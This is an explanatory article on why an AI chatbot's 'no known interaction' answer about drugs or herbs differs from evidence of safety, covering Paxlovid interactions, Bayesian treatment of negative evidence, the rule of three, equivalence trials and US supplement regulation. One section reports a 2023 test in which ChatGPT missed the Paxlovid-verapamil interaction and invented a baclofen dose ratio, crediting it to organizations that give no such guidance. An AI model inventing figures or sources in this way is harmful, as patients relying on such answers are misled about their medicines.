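# How AI Answers Should Distinguish "No Known Interaction" from "Safe"

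## What is the difference between "no known interaction" and "safe"?

A drug interaction occurs when taking one substance changes the effect or blood level of another. Doctors and pharmacists check for interactions when they prescribe and dispense, and many people now check at home by asking an AI chatbot. For example, someone who takes a prescription medicine every day might ask whether it is all right to add a herb that few researchers have studied, and the chatbot might answer that there is no known interaction.

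The chatbot's answer, "no known interaction", can be true in two cases. Researchers may have given the herb and the medicine to a group of volunteers and found no harm, in a test that would probably have detected a harm of a stated size. That is evidence of safety. Or nobody may have tested the combination well enough to find a harm, or at all, which is absence of evidence. The word "safe" applies only in the first case, and only to harms large enough for the test to detect.

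The problem is worst for supplements, herbs, new drugs and illicit drugs that have few or no human studies on the question asked. A chatbot that calls an herb safe when there are not enough data to tell gives false reassurance. This is one form of over-closure, which means concluding "no" from an incomplete record. Under-closure is the opposite mistake of answering "unknown" when a complete record supports "no". People may then give up a useful product unnecessarily or learn to ignore warnings.

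Many people could receive such answers. KFF (2026), a US health policy research organization, polled 1,343 adults in late February and early March 2026 and found that 32% had used AI for health information or advice in the past year. Of the 29% who had used it for physical health, 58% later followed up with a doctor or other provider. For the remaining four in ten or so, the chatbot's answer may have been the last advice they received. In a second poll, from May, KFF (2026) found that 29% of adults used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. Worldwide, more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT healthcare questions, according to OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026).

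None of these counts separates out questions about interactions, but they do suggest that users are satisfied. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) reported that nearly all who use chatbots for health find the information helpful, drawing on a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June. Satisfaction is weak evidence that the answers are well founded, because someone who got a baseless "no known interaction" and came to no harm would be just as pleased as someone who got a well-founded one.

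### How interactions arise

Paxlovid, Pfizer's antiviral for COVID-19, illustrates the mechanisms well because one of its two ingredients is included to cause an interaction. Nirmatrelvir attacks the virus. Ritonavir, which has no effect on the virus, keeps nirmatrelvir at a higher level in the blood by blocking CYP3A, a family of enzymes in the liver and gut that break down many medicines. Blocking these enzymes also slows the breakdown of any other medicines the patient takes that depend on them. Ritonavir interacts with hundreds of drugs, according to Science-Based Medicine, a blog on medical evidence.

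FDA, the US medicines regulator, warns in Paxlovid's label that medicines CYP3A normally clears can build up, sometimes to a life-threatening level. Some substances speed up the CYP3A enzymes, and then Paxlovid's own level may fall too low to work. The herb St John's wort does this, and FDA rules out taking it with Paxlovid. Paxlovid can also increase the absorption of certain drugs by blocking P-gp, a pump in the gut wall that pushes them back out before they reach the blood.

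Other interactions occur without any change in blood levels. If two substances both slow the heart, or both cause drowsiness, their effects can add up. Both kinds of interaction can also occur together. The case report *Profound Synergistic Bradycardia* describes Paxlovid taken with three heart drugs, ranolazine, diltiazem and metoprolol. The ritonavir in Paxlovid probably raised ranolazine and diltiazem to toxic levels by blocking the enzymes that break them down, and diltiazem and metoprolol each slow the heart even at ordinary doses.

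A pharmacologist who knows what a substance does in the body can predict an interaction that nobody has tested. For an obscure herb, that knowledge is often missing.

### Five situations behind the same answer

At least five states of affairs can lead a chatbot to tell the person with the herb that there is no known interaction.

1. Good studies looked for an interaction and found none. Researchers gave people both substances, measured levels or effects, and saw no change that matters.
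2. Many people take both, and no reports of harm have come in. Here the evidence comes from pharmacovigilance, the collection and analysis of reports of harm from products already in use. Its worth depends on whether anyone would have noticed the harm, connected it with the combination and reported it.
3. Nobody has studied the pair, and nothing in the way the two substances act gives reason for concern.
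4. Nobody has studied the pair, but the way the substances act does give reason for concern. The herb might, say, block the enzyme that clears the medicine.
5. An interaction is on record, and the model has not learned it or did not find it.

Only the studies in the first case are evidence of safety on their own. Long use without reported harm may be almost as strong as evidence or very weak, depending on how likely it is that any harm would have been reported. If an interaction is on record, "no known interaction" is false, but the user can't tell that from the wording.

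The two unstudied cases are hard to tell apart because "no reason for concern" is ambiguous. It can mean that pharmacologists examined the herb's ingredients and found none that affect the relevant enzymes. It can also mean that nobody has examined the ingredients, so the lack of concern reflects a lack of evidence. A laboratory test can quickly move a herb from one case to the other.

Drug references often cover untested pairs, and some explain the concern. The *Paxlovid Drug Drug Interactions Guide for Providers*, from the hospital system M Health Fairview, says that combining Paxlovid with the antibiotic erythromycin "has not been studied, but may increase Erythromycin concentrations", and advises caution because erythromycin can disturb the heart's rhythm. A chatbot could shorten that entry to "no known interaction" without saying anything literally false, but it would leave out the useful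 part, which is the warning about higher erythromycin levels and the heart.

Missing information can also be a reason to act. FDA's *PAXLOVID Patient Eligibility Screening Checklist Tool for Prescribers* (2026) has pharmacists refer a patient to a prescriber when "sufficient information is not available to assess for a potential drug interaction". It separately lists the need to change another medicine because of a potential interaction. The missing information may be the patient's medication list as often as a study, but in either case the pharmacist cannot assume that there is no interaction.

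### The world's silence, the source's and the model's

When an answer reports no known interaction, information may be missing for any of three reasons. Sometimes nobody has done the research, so searching won't help. Sometimes the knowledge exists, but the particular label, database or website doesn't include it. And sometimes a source has the information, but the model leaves it out of the answer. The person asking about the herb sees the same sentence each time, but the first problem requires new research, the second a better reference, and the third a better model.

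When a source doesn't list an interaction, how much we can conclude depends on the source's coverage, meaning the share of real interactions it would list. A missing entry is informative if the list would almost certainly include the interaction, but not if the list is partial.

A source can omit an interaction that matters, as FDA's fact sheet did with Paxlovid and verapamil, a common blood pressure medicine. When FDA first authorized Paxlovid in December 2021, its fact sheet for healthcare providers included a table of interacting drugs, but verapamil was missing from the table until February 1, 2023. FDA's memorandum on the change, *Emergency Use Authorization (EUA) for PAXLOVID* (2023), acknowledges that other references listed the interaction, including the label for ritonavir (one of the drugs in Paxlovid), the US National Institutes of Health treatment guidelines, and the University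 of Liverpool's online interaction checker. In December 2022, UCLA's hospital guidance, *Paxlovid DDI Guidance* (2022), was already advising clinicians to use verapamil with caution or, if needed, to halve the dose for eight days.

FDA says it had given priority to drugs that patients needed to stop or take at a different dose. The fact sheet also warned that the table was not comprehensive. By January 2, 2023, the agency had found six reports of an interaction between the two drugs, most often involving a slow heartbeat and low blood pressure. Three of the six patients went into intensive or critical care. FDA also found a report of a death from cardiogenic shock, in which the heart fails to pump enough blood, but did not count it separately because it suspected the report described one of the same six patients. The reports show that a drug's absence from an official table did not rule out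 serious harm, but they cannot show how often the combination causes harm or whether a fuller table would have prevented any of it. The table now includes verapamil, and FDA still describes it as a guide that is "not considered a comprehensive list".

The same pair of drugs became a well-known example of a model missing an interaction. Pharmacists at Long Island University asked the free version of ChatGPT real questions that their drug information service had received in 2022 and 2023, and judged 10 of its 39 answers satisfactory. When asked about Paxlovid and verapamil, ChatGPT indicated that there were no reports of an interaction, according to *Failing to check AI-generated advice could endanger patients* (2023), a press release from the American Society of Health-System Pharmacists (ASHP). Verapamil had been in FDA's table for ten months when the pharmacists presented the work in December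 2023.

The failure may be partly due to timing, because the model behind the free ChatGPT was trained mostly on text written before Paxlovid was authorized. But its ingredient ritonavir had been in use for decades, and a model that could not connect the brand name with ritonavir had no basis for saying what people had or had not reported.

The press release and the news coverage describe that answer differently. *ChatGPT struggles to answer medical questions, new research finds*, a CNN story on KSL, reports that ChatGPT said taking the two medicines together would cause no adverse effects. That is a prediction about the patient, whereas the press release's version only describes what has been reported. Neither account quotes the answer, so it is unclear which version ChatGPT gave, or at what point "no reports" and "no harm" were treated as the same thing.

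The test is also limited by the questions it left out. The pharmacists began with 45 questions and, according to ASHP, dropped six because there was too little literature to support an answer. That was reasonable for comparing a chatbot with a known right answer, but those six were the closest in the set to the question about the herb, and the study didn't score them. An example reported by KSL suggests how ChatGPT might have answered them. The researchers asked how to convert a spinal dose of baclofen, a drug for muscle spasms, into an oral dose. They could find no scientifically established ratio, but ChatGPT supplied one, attributed it to two medical organizations that offer no such guidance, and mixed up its units, which made its worked example wrong by a factor of 1,000.

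Science-Based Medicine describes a March 2024 study in which GPT-4, the next model in the series, identified every drug interaction in 39 patient cases. The two results do not measure the same thing, because the later researchers wrote their own cases, while questions sent to a drug information service tend to lack an obvious answer. Both models are also long out of date. The 2023 episode is still a useful, clear example of the error, but it is not evidence of how often current chatbots make it.

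### Confidence, retrieval and the quality of evidence

A few terms from AI research and medicine help describe what a better answer would need. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are correct. Verbalized uncertainty is doubt that the model expresses in words or numbers. Abstention means declining to give a definite answer because the information does not support one, which would have been the right response to the baclofen question.

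Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) has a model answer from documents fetched for the question instead of relying on what it learned in training. This is the obvious fix when the model lacks information that exists elsewhere, but it doesn't help when no evidence exists, and it can pass a source's omissions on to the user. For example, a system that fetched only FDA's Paxlovid fact sheet in 2022 would have found no verapamil in the table and could have answered "no known interaction" with a genuine citation.

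Evidence certainty is a rating of how far a body of studies can be trusted. The usual scale, GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), has four levels. High certainty means reviewers are very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate. Moderate certainty means the true effect is probably close but could be substantially different. Low certainty means it may well be substantially different, and very low certainty means it probably is. Randomized trials start at high and observational studies usually start at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for problems such as biased methods, conflicting results or too few participants, and occasionally raise it, for instance when an effect is very large.

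GRADE rates studies, so it can't give a rating when there are none. A "very low" rating therefore doesn't mean "no evidence". A GRADE rating is also different from a model's confidence. A model can be 95% sure, and right, that nobody has tested the herb with the medicine.

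## When does finding nothing count as evidence of safety?

In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, the statisticians Altman and Bland (1995) applied this common medical warning to clinical trials that find no clear difference between two treatments. Researchers conventionally call a result "not significant" if chance alone would produce a difference at least that large more than 5% of the time when the treatments are really equal. Doctors often call such a trial "negative", as if it had shown the treatments to be the same. Altman and Bland argued that the trial has usually only failed to show a difference.

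Their main example was a trial comparing two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins, the drug octreotide and an injection procedure called sclerotherapy. A calculation had suggested that the trial needed 1,800 patients, but the investigators enrolled 100. With so few, they had a 5% chance of getting a significant result even if one treatment was better by enough to matter. The investigators concluded that the two were equally effective, but their 95% confidence interval, the range of differences reasonably compatible with the data, included differences of up to 20 percentage points in the cure rate.

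Small trials like this were common. Altman and Bland cite a check of 71 trials that appeared in a leading journal in 1978 and 1979 and found no significant result. Only 30% were large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting even a 50% difference between treatments. Real effects can go undetected for years in such trials. Only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack found a significant benefit, but the 24 trials combined showed a 22% reduction in deaths.

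When someone says there is no evidence that A causes B, Altman and Bland advise asking first whether there is any information at all. The same question should come first for a claim of "no known interaction."

If a pharmacologist gives volunteers a herb and a medicine, measures carefully and sees no change, that is some reason to think the two don't interact. *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (Oaksford and Hahn, 2004) examines when this kind of reasoning works. Logic textbooks treat it as a fallacy, with examples such as "ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't". Oaksford and Hahn argue that these examples are weak rather than unsound, and that other arguments of the same form can be strong, depending on the probabilities involved.

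### How much a clean result should change the odds

The calculation needs three numbers, which Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, apply to a drug that may be toxic:

- *h* is the probability, before the test, that the substance is harmful.
- *n* is the chance that the test shows a harm if there is one.
- *l* is the chance that the test shows no harm if there is none.

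If 100 of 1,000 herbs cause a harmful interaction with some medicine, *h* is 0.1. Researchers test all 1,000 with a method for which *n* is 0.8 and *l* is 0.95. Then 20 of the harmful herbs and 855 of the 900 harmless ones get a clean result. Of the 875 herbs with clean results, about 98% are harmless, compared with 90% of all the herbs tested.

In general, by Bayes' theorem:

P(harmless | no harm seen) = *l*(1 − *h*) / [*l*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *n*)*h*]

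The numerator is the share of all substances that are harmless and get a clean result. The denominator is that share plus the share that are harmful but that the test missed.

Suppose the test is poor, with *n* at 0.05. It misses 95 of the 100 harmful herbs, so 855 of 950 clean results are correct, which is 90%. The researchers have learned nothing, because their test raises an alarm 5% of the time whether or not the herb is harmful. The investigators in the octreotide trial were in almost exactly this position, with a 5% chance of detecting a real difference and about the same chance of reporting one that didn't exist.

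If nobody runs a test, nobody can see a harm, so *n* is 0 and *l* is 1. The formula then gives 1 − *h*, or 90% again.

| Chance that the test shows a real harm (*n*) | Probability of harmlessness after a clean result, starting from 90% | The same, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 90% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 66% |
| 0.8 | 98% | 83% |
| 0.99 | 99.9% | 99% |

*Calculated with* l *at 0.95.*

The table shows how a chatbot could usually be right without having any evidence. If 90% of herbs are harmless with a given medicine, a chatbot that calls every untested herb safe will be right nine times in ten, but it will be wrong about every herb that does harm.

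The chance of harm after a clean result also depends on the starting probability. Suppose laboratory work shows that a herb blocks the enzyme that clears the medicine, and a pharmacologist puts the chance of harm at 50%. A clean result from the same fairly good test then leaves a 17% chance of harm. For an obscure herb, the starting figure is mostly a guess. The quality of the test is easier to judge, and its effect can be calculated separately. Whatever the starting odds, a clean result multiplies the odds of harmlessness by *l*/(1 − *n*), which is 4.75 for the fairly good test and 1 for the useless one.

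Finding a harm is often more conclusive than failing to find one. If harm and harmlessness start out equally likely, a bad result from the test with a sensitivity (*n*) of 0.8 makes harm 94% likely, but a clean result makes harmlessness only 83% likely. Hahn and colleagues show that, from even odds, a bad result is more conclusive whenever specificity (*l*) is higher than sensitivity and the two add up to more than 1, which is often the case for clinical tests. The comparison can reverse when harm is unlikely before testing. At a starting risk of 10%, a bad result from this test raises the probability of harm only to 64%.

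Results reported as "no effect" also differ widely in strength, even in the best journals. About a fifth of the 207 original articles that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published in 2015 reported no effect on at least one main outcome. *Bayesian reanalysis of null results reported in medicine* calculates, for 43 such results, how much better "no effect" predicted the data than "some effect" did. The support for "no effect" was strong on average but highly variable, and larger samples generally gave stronger support.

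### Bear tracks in the snow

The philosopher Stephens argues in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (*Informal Logic*, 2011) that the slogan is usually false, provided that somebody looked. He imagines a cabin in the snow with no bear tracks around it. Tracks are more likely if a bear has visited than if none has, so their absence makes a visit less likely than it seemed before, unless the visit was already certain.

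Whether finding nothing counts as evidence of safety depends on everything else one knows. Stephens imagines a friend at the cabin who likes to cover up bear tracks. With that friend around, the snow will be clean whether or not a bear came, so clean snow is not evidence that no bear came. Drug safety has a similar problem, because patients and doctors don't report every harm they see.

Whether anyone has looked matters for the same reason. Someone who never goes outside has almost no chance of seeing tracks, whether or not there is a bear. Stephens applies this to medicines, arguing that if nobody has looked for a drug's harmful side effects, the lack of any on record is not even slight evidence that it has none.

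He also concedes that his argument shows only the direction in which belief should move. A null result from a trial with a 6% chance of finding a real harm and a 5% chance of a false alarm would count as evidence of safety by his definition, but it would change the probability by only a fraction of a percentage point. Altman and Bland could therefore accept his reasoning and still object to calling the octreotide trial negative. Someone deciding whether to take a herb needs to know the size of the change, which requires estimates of *n* and *l*.

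### Closed lists and open lists

Most people who ask about a combination rely on written sources. For them, *n* is replaced by coverage, which means whether the source would list the interaction if it existed.

A railway timetable is the standard example of a source with nearly complete coverage. Hahn and colleagues borrow it from the philosopher Douglas Walton. A traveler who wants to know whether the 13:00 train from London to Newcastle stops at Hatfield finds no mention of Hatfield in the timetable and concludes that the train doesn't stop there. The conclusion is reliable because a timetable is meant to list every stop. Philosophers call this kind of completeness epistemic closure. In computer science, a program that uses the closed-world assumption treats any statement it can't derive from its database as false, while one that uses the open-world assumption treats it as unknown.

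FDA's first Paxlovid table was not meant to be a complete list, so verapamil's absence from it did not prove that the two drugs could be combined.

Closure comes in degrees. In another of Hahn and colleagues' examples, the organizer of a staff picnic reports that Smith hasn't said he isn't coming. If everyone has replied, this means Smith is coming. It is no evidence at all if nobody has replied, and it becomes stronger evidence as more people reply. *Missing data as data* gives a similar example about crime: assuming that people answer truthfully, hearing of no burglaries from 99% of a city's population is much better evidence that burglary is rare than hearing of none from 10%.

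The formula for a clean test has only two outcomes, but a reference has three. It can list an interaction, state that there is none, or contain nothing about the pair. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Damned by Faint Praise*, give a version of Bayes' theorem for the third outcome, which they use to explain why lukewarm praise in a reference letter can hurt an applicant. Applied to interactions, it reads:

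P(no interaction | nothing listed) = P(nothing listed | no interaction) × P(no interaction) / P(nothing listed)

Whether a missing entry is reassuring depends on how often the source omits pairs that interact compared with pairs that don't. Suppose again that 10% of pairs interact, and consider three invented sources.

A thorough database lists 95% of real interactions, states "no interaction" for 20% of harmless pairs, and has no entry for the other 80% of harmless pairs. If a pair has a 90% chance of being harmless before the search, finding no entry raises that chance to about 99%.

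A short leaflet lists 10% of the real interactions and describes 10% of the harmless pairs as harmless. It omits both kinds of pair equally often, so a missing entry leaves the probability that a pair is harmless at 90%.

A manufacturer's brochure is much more likely to include favorable results than unfavorable ones. It lists 60% of the harmless pairs as having no interaction, but only 10% of the real interactions. A missing entry makes an interaction more likely, because the company would probably have advertised a clean result. The probability of an interaction doubles from 10% to 20%.

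A user told that there is "no known interaction" would therefore need to know which source the chatbot had searched.

Some authors now specify what kind of gap in the evidence they mean. *Glycyrrhizic Acid Class Compounds in Immune Checkpoint Inhibitor Therapy*, a November 2026 review of licorice compounds and a type of cancer drug, separates three negative statements: that the search identified no study, that an identified study did not report a particular result, and that a measurement is possible in principle but nobody has made it yet. The review also dates its search, so a single missed paper from before that date would disprove a statement of the first kind.

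### Do people reason this way?

Oaksford and Hahn's 2004 experiment suggested that people are sensitive to the amount of negative evidence. Participants found an argument more convincing when it rested on 50 tests than on one. Hahn and colleagues ran two follow-up experiments in 2005.

In one experiment, 73 students and staff read short dialogues on four topics, such as whether privatizing public transport is beneficial, and rated from 0 to 10 how convinced a character should be by an argument. Arguments from a reliable source, such as a research body, averaged 5.58, while those from an unreliable one, such as passersby interviewed on television, averaged 3.21. That difference was about nine times the difference between positive claims ("it is beneficial"), which averaged 4.53, and negative claims ("it is not beneficial"), which averaged 4.27. Ratings averaged 4.47 when the character already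 leaned more strongly toward the conclusion and 4.32 otherwise. All three differences were statistically significant.

A source had stated the negative claims in those dialogues, so the experiment provides little evidence about missing entries. The other experiment tested missing entries directly. Hahn and colleagues asked 72 undergraduates about four records: a library catalog, hospital notes, a newspaper archive and a train timetable. Each student saw one version of the argument for each record. The versions relied on the record stating that something was so, stating that it was not, or omitting one of those statements.

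Students always found an argument from a missing statement weaker than one from an explicit positive statement, but how much weaker depended on the record. For the library, "the catalog doesn't say the book is absent, so it is there" averaged 6.16, while "the catalog doesn't say the book is there, so it is absent" averaged 4.0. The first argument has the same form as the one about ghosts. Across all four records, arguments of that form averaged 3.36, well above zero. Students rated the two forms about equally for the newspaper archive and rated the ghost form lower for the remaining two records.

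These results fit the idea that people consider what a record would normally contain. They don't establish it, because the researchers chose records that seemed to differ in completeness and did not report asking students how complete they thought each record was. People also know from experience how timetables and library catalogs work, but few have comparable experience with interaction databases, and a chatbot's answer may not name the one it used.

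### What zero cases in a group of people can rule out

For harms that either happen or don't, such as a serious bleed, a simple calculation shows how much a clean record is worth. Suppose *N* people take a combination and none is harmed. If the true risk is *p*, the chance that all of them escape is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *N* times. The 95% upper limit is the risk at which that chance falls to 5%:

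*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*N*)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for large groups the limit is close to 3/*N*, which is known as the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to use the rule when reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. They credit a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, although medical writers had discussed the rule as early as 1975.

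If 12 volunteers take a herb with a medicine and none is harmed, the exact 95% upper limit on the risk of harm is 22%. A combination that harmed one person in five would still have about a 7% chance of leaving all 12 unharmed. The shortcut of dividing 3 by the number of people gives 25%, which is why Eypasch and colleagues restrict it to groups of more than 30. If 3,000 people take the combination and none is harmed, the limit is one in a thousand. If a million people then took it, a risk just under that limit would harm nearly a thousand of them.

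The difference between "none seen" and "none" can matter a great deal. *The First Positive* considers a test that has given no false positives in 13,000 tries, for a condition that affects one person in 250,000. If the test's false-positive rate is truly zero, everyone who tests positive has the condition, but if the rate is one in 13,000, only 4.9% of them do.

The rule of three also assumes that researchers would have noticed every case. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* therefore recommends asking how thoroughly they looked for harm, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. If they would have noticed only one case in ten, finding no cases among 3,000 people is no stronger evidence than a thorough search finding none among 300, and the upper limit rises from 0.1% to 1%. A trial that lasts a week can't rule out a harm that takes a year to develop, however many people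 take part.

Treating an upper limit as an estimate of the risk can make a harm that nobody had look more common than one that somebody did. Suppose that among 100 patients one has a headache and none has liver damage. The observed rate for headache is 1%, while the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3% for liver damage. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a 2024 review, warns of this paradox because regulatory guidance favors the rule for harms that appeared only after a drug went on sale. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several limits gives an increasingly pessimistic result. If none of the 100 patients had any of five harms, adding the five limits gives 15%, but the limit for having at least one of the five is still 3%.

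One alternative is to start from what is already known about the substance. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) argue that prior knowledge is especially valuable when no events have occurred, because the data alone contain so little information. Starting from "complete ignorance" still requires choosing an assumption, since there are several standard ways to express ignorance. If 12 people have taken a substance and none was harmed, one gives an expected risk of about 7% and another about 4%. They advise that "it is better to be candid than conservative". For a herb, that would mean stating what pharmacologists know about its action, along with the number of people who have taken it without harm.

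### How 12 volunteers can be enough

Interaction studies are usually small. FDA's *M12 Drug Interaction Studies* (2024), a set of questions and answers for drug companies, gives a typical size of about 12 to 20 people. By the rule of three, a study that small can't exclude even a fairly common harm. But it can be good evidence that no relevant interaction exists, because researchers measure the drug's level in every volunteer's blood instead of waiting for a rare event.

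In a common design, each volunteer takes the medicine once alone and once with the other substance. Researchers calculate the ratio between the two blood levels, average it across the volunteers, and put a 90% confidence interval around the average. A ratio of 100% means no change. They then compare the interval with a no-effect range, which the FDA defines as changes too small to call for clinical action, such as a different dose or extra monitoring. The whole interval has to fit within that range, so an average close to 100% or a change that is "not significant" isn't enough.

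The default no-effect range is 80% to 125%. A fall to 80% and a rise to 125% are proportionally equal (1/0.8 = 1.25). The FDA prefers a range based on how a medicine's effects vary with its level, and considers the default overly conservative for most drugs. A medicine with a narrow margin between a helpful and a toxic dose may need a tighter range. The same guidance took effect in the European Union on November 30, 2024, according to the European Medicines Agency's *ICH M12 Guideline on drug interaction studies* (2024).

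Whether 12 people are enough depends mainly on how much the medicine's level varies in one person from one occasion to the next. If it varies by about 15% and the herb has no effect on average, the interval will run from roughly 90% to 112%, well inside the default range. If it varies by 40% with the same average, the interval will run from roughly 75% to 133%, which is too wide to rule out a change that matters.

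*Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025), a guide for biologists, explains that an ordinary statistical test can provide evidence against "no effect" but never for it. In an equivalence test, researchers instead decide in advance how large an effect would matter, then check whether the data rule out one that large. Checking a 90% interval against a no-effect range is a test of this kind. The octreotide trial would have failed it with a limit of, say, 10 percentage points, because its interval reached 20.

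Researchers have tested some herbs in this way. *Effects of Ginkgo biloba extracts on diazepam metabolism* (2010) describes 12 healthy men who took the sedative diazepam before and after 28 days of ginkgo. Earlier reports had suggested that ginkgo affects an enzyme that breaks down diazepam. The 90% confidence intervals were well within 80% to 125%.

"No known interaction" is stronger evidence of safety when a study has looked for an interaction and found none, as happened with ginkgo and the blood thinner rivaroxaban. The entry in the trial registry, ISRCTN's *A clinical trial to investigate the effects of Ginkgo biloba extract*, states that no clinically relevant interactions of the extract were known, but that a stronger effect of blood thinners "cannot be excluded". The extract's manufacturer ran the trial. The 41 volunteers took rivaroxaban alone, then again on the first and last days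 of an eight-day course of ginkgo. The researchers measured the level of rivaroxaban and its effect on clotting, and all the 90% intervals fell within 80% to 125%. "No known interaction" was an accurate description of the pair before and after the trial, but afterward it was supported by a test that would probably have revealed a change of 25% or more.

A reassuring title can leave out an exception. Zahner (2019), in *No Clinically Relevant Interactions of St. John's Wort Extract Ze 117*, reports tests of an extract low in hyperforin, the ingredient thought to cause most of the herb's interactions. The abstract describes the results for the test drugs as falling well within the default range of 80% to 125%, but also reports that total exposure to one of them, the cough medicine dextromethorphan, rose by 48%. The researchers judged the rise weak and not clinically relevant, and they may be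 right, since the default range is strict. But the conclusion for that drug depends on their judgment, not on an interval inside the range. It also applies only to this extract, so FDA's warning against taking St John's wort with Paxlovid still stands.

Studies of this kind can be strong evidence about blood levels and still miss other harms. Two drugs' effects can add up without changing the blood level of either drug, so it helped that the rivaroxaban researchers also measured clotting. An average may not show a large change in a few people, so FDA also asks for the spread of individual results. And if a combination caused a severe reaction in one person in 50, a study of 12 people would have only about a 22% chance of seeing even one case, which makes it very weak evidence about rare reactions.

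For blood levels, however, one good study can cover many pairs that nobody has tested. FDA acknowledges that testing every combination is not feasible, so companies test a new drug with substances that strongly affect a particular enzyme. If a strong blocker of CYP3A doesn't change the drug's level, then under FDA's guidance one can generally assume weaker blockers won't either. The inference is less secure for transport proteins such as P-gp, and it covers only the mechanism tested. Within those limits, a pharmacist could have good evidence that a herb won't raise a medicine's level by blocking CYP3A, even though no study has tested the two together.

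## Why is so little known about how supplements interact with medicines?

The FDA expects companies developing a new drug to test it with substances that strongly affect the enzymes that clear it from the body, but US law doesn't require companies that sell herbs to do similar tests. Most of what researchers know about how herbs interact with medicines comes from volunteer studies of a few popular plants and from recorded cases of patients being harmed.

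### What a company must show before it sells a supplement

The Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994 (DSHEA) treats supplements as a kind of food. FDA has no authority to approve them before sale, and a company generally does not have to give the agency its evidence of safety "before or after it markets its products", according to FDA's *Questions and Answers on Dietary Supplements*. The company is still responsible for selling a safe product. It must follow manufacturing rules on identity, purity and strength, and it must list the ingredients on the label, although it can leave out the amount of each one in a "proprietary blend". FDA does not test supplements before people buy them, and it can't keep a complete list of them because it often doesn't know when a new product goes on sale.

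The rules are stricter for a new dietary ingredient, meaning one that no company marketed in the United States before October 15, 1994. A company must send FDA its safety information at least 75 days before selling a product containing one, unless the ingredient is already in the food supply in a chemically unaltered form. But FDA acknowledges in *New Dietary Ingredients in Dietary Supplements* that there is no authoritative list of the ingredients sold before that date. Each company decides for itself whether its ingredient is new, and documents the earlier sales if it is not.

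The notice must show a history of use or other evidence that the product "will reasonably be expected to be safe". FDA doesn't require a specific type of evidence, but recommends at least a thorough search of the scientific literature, including reports of adverse effects. If nobody has studied the ingredient with any medicine, that search will find no interactions. A company can therefore follow all of FDA's recommendations without learning whether the ingredient is safe to take with prescription drugs.

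In October 2026, FDA issued final guidance on how to show a new ingredient's identity and safety. According to Daniells (2026), in *NDI notifications*, the guidance suggests 25 years as a benchmark for a documented history of safe use. Long use offers some reassurance about a herb taken alone, but it is much weaker evidence about a combination, especially with a recent drug. Paxlovid, for example, has been on the market for only five years, so most of a herb's 25-year record would predate it.

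A second change could affect the exemption for food ingredients. Companies can decide for themselves that a substance is "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS) in food, and they don't have to tell FDA. In August 2026 the agency proposed to make that notice mandatory (Masterson, 2026, *FDA proposes mandatory GRAS notifications*). Under the proposal, FDA would learn more about what companies add to food, but no one would have to test how those substances interact with medicines.

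The basic rule of 1994 still stands, and people disagree about whether it should. In July, the American College of Physicians called for stronger regulation, including approval before sale (*ACP says underregulated dietary supplements endanger public health*, 2026). Its main complaint, according to Nutritional Outlook (2026), is that the law relies too heavily on catching problems after products are on sale. The Natural Products Association (2026), which represents the industry, replied that approval would restrict access to safe products, stifle new ingredients and raise prices. A more modest proposal, the Dietary Supplement Listing Act of 2026, would create a public database of products and their ingredients without giving FDA the power to approve them, according to the trade body CRN. The database would show FDA what is on sale, but not who takes it or what they take it with. Requiring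 approval before sale would fill the gap on interactions only if companies had to study interactions to get approval.

The European Union treats many herbal products as medicines. Under a 2004 directive, a company can register a traditional herbal medicine without clinical trials if people have used it medicinally for at least 30 years, normally including 15 in the EU. The company must submit a review of the published safety data and an expert report, and the product must meet the quality standards for medicines. A regulator examines the product before it goes on sale, which doesn't happen with most US supplements. But companies can also sell many of the same herbs in the EU as food supplements under food law.

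### How a harm gets lost on the way to a database

After a supplement goes on sale in the US, the company must report serious harms to FDA. The U.S. Code's *Serious adverse event reporting for dietary supplements* (2021) defines these as death, a life-threatening event, a hospital stay, lasting disability, a birth defect, or any event that needs treatment to prevent one of these. The Code gives the company 15 business days to forward such a report after receiving it through the address or phone number on the label. The company must also keep records of every report, serious or not, for six years, and FDA can look at them during inspections, according to the Natural Products Association's *Adverse event reporting for dietary supplements*.

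All of this depends on someone contacting the company. Suppose a man takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and starts a herbal blend that strengthens its effect.

**He may not notice the harm.** Heavier bruising is easy to ignore. An interaction that weakens a medicine is even harder to spot, because it causes no new symptom and looks like the treatment failing. *Herb–Drug Interactions* (Babos, Heinan and colleagues, 2021) includes published cases of a pregnancy in a woman who took St John's wort with an oral contraceptive, and of rising virus levels in two people who took horsetail with HIV drugs.

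**He may not connect the bleeding with the herb.** Warfarin can cause bleeding on its own, so it is the obvious explanation. Ruling out other causes is difficult even for doctors who write up a case for a journal. Babos and colleagues judged that other causes had not been fully ruled out in 46 of 107 published cases.

**His doctor may not know about the herb.** *Everyday Evaluation of Herb/Dietary Supplement–Drug Interaction* (Souza-Peres, Flores and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that up to 70% of people who use supplements don't tell their healthcare provider. Telling the doctor may not be enough. In a British study the paper also cites, 37% of health professionals were unaware of any interaction between supplements and prescription medicines.

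**The harm may go unreported.** A doctor who suspects the blend might record this only in the patient's notes. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* (Kim, Oh and Jeong, 2026) points out that a substantial amount of important medication-safety information exists only in such notes. If the man phones the company instead, it has to forward his report only if the harm was serious. A long nosebleed that stops without treatment would probably not count.

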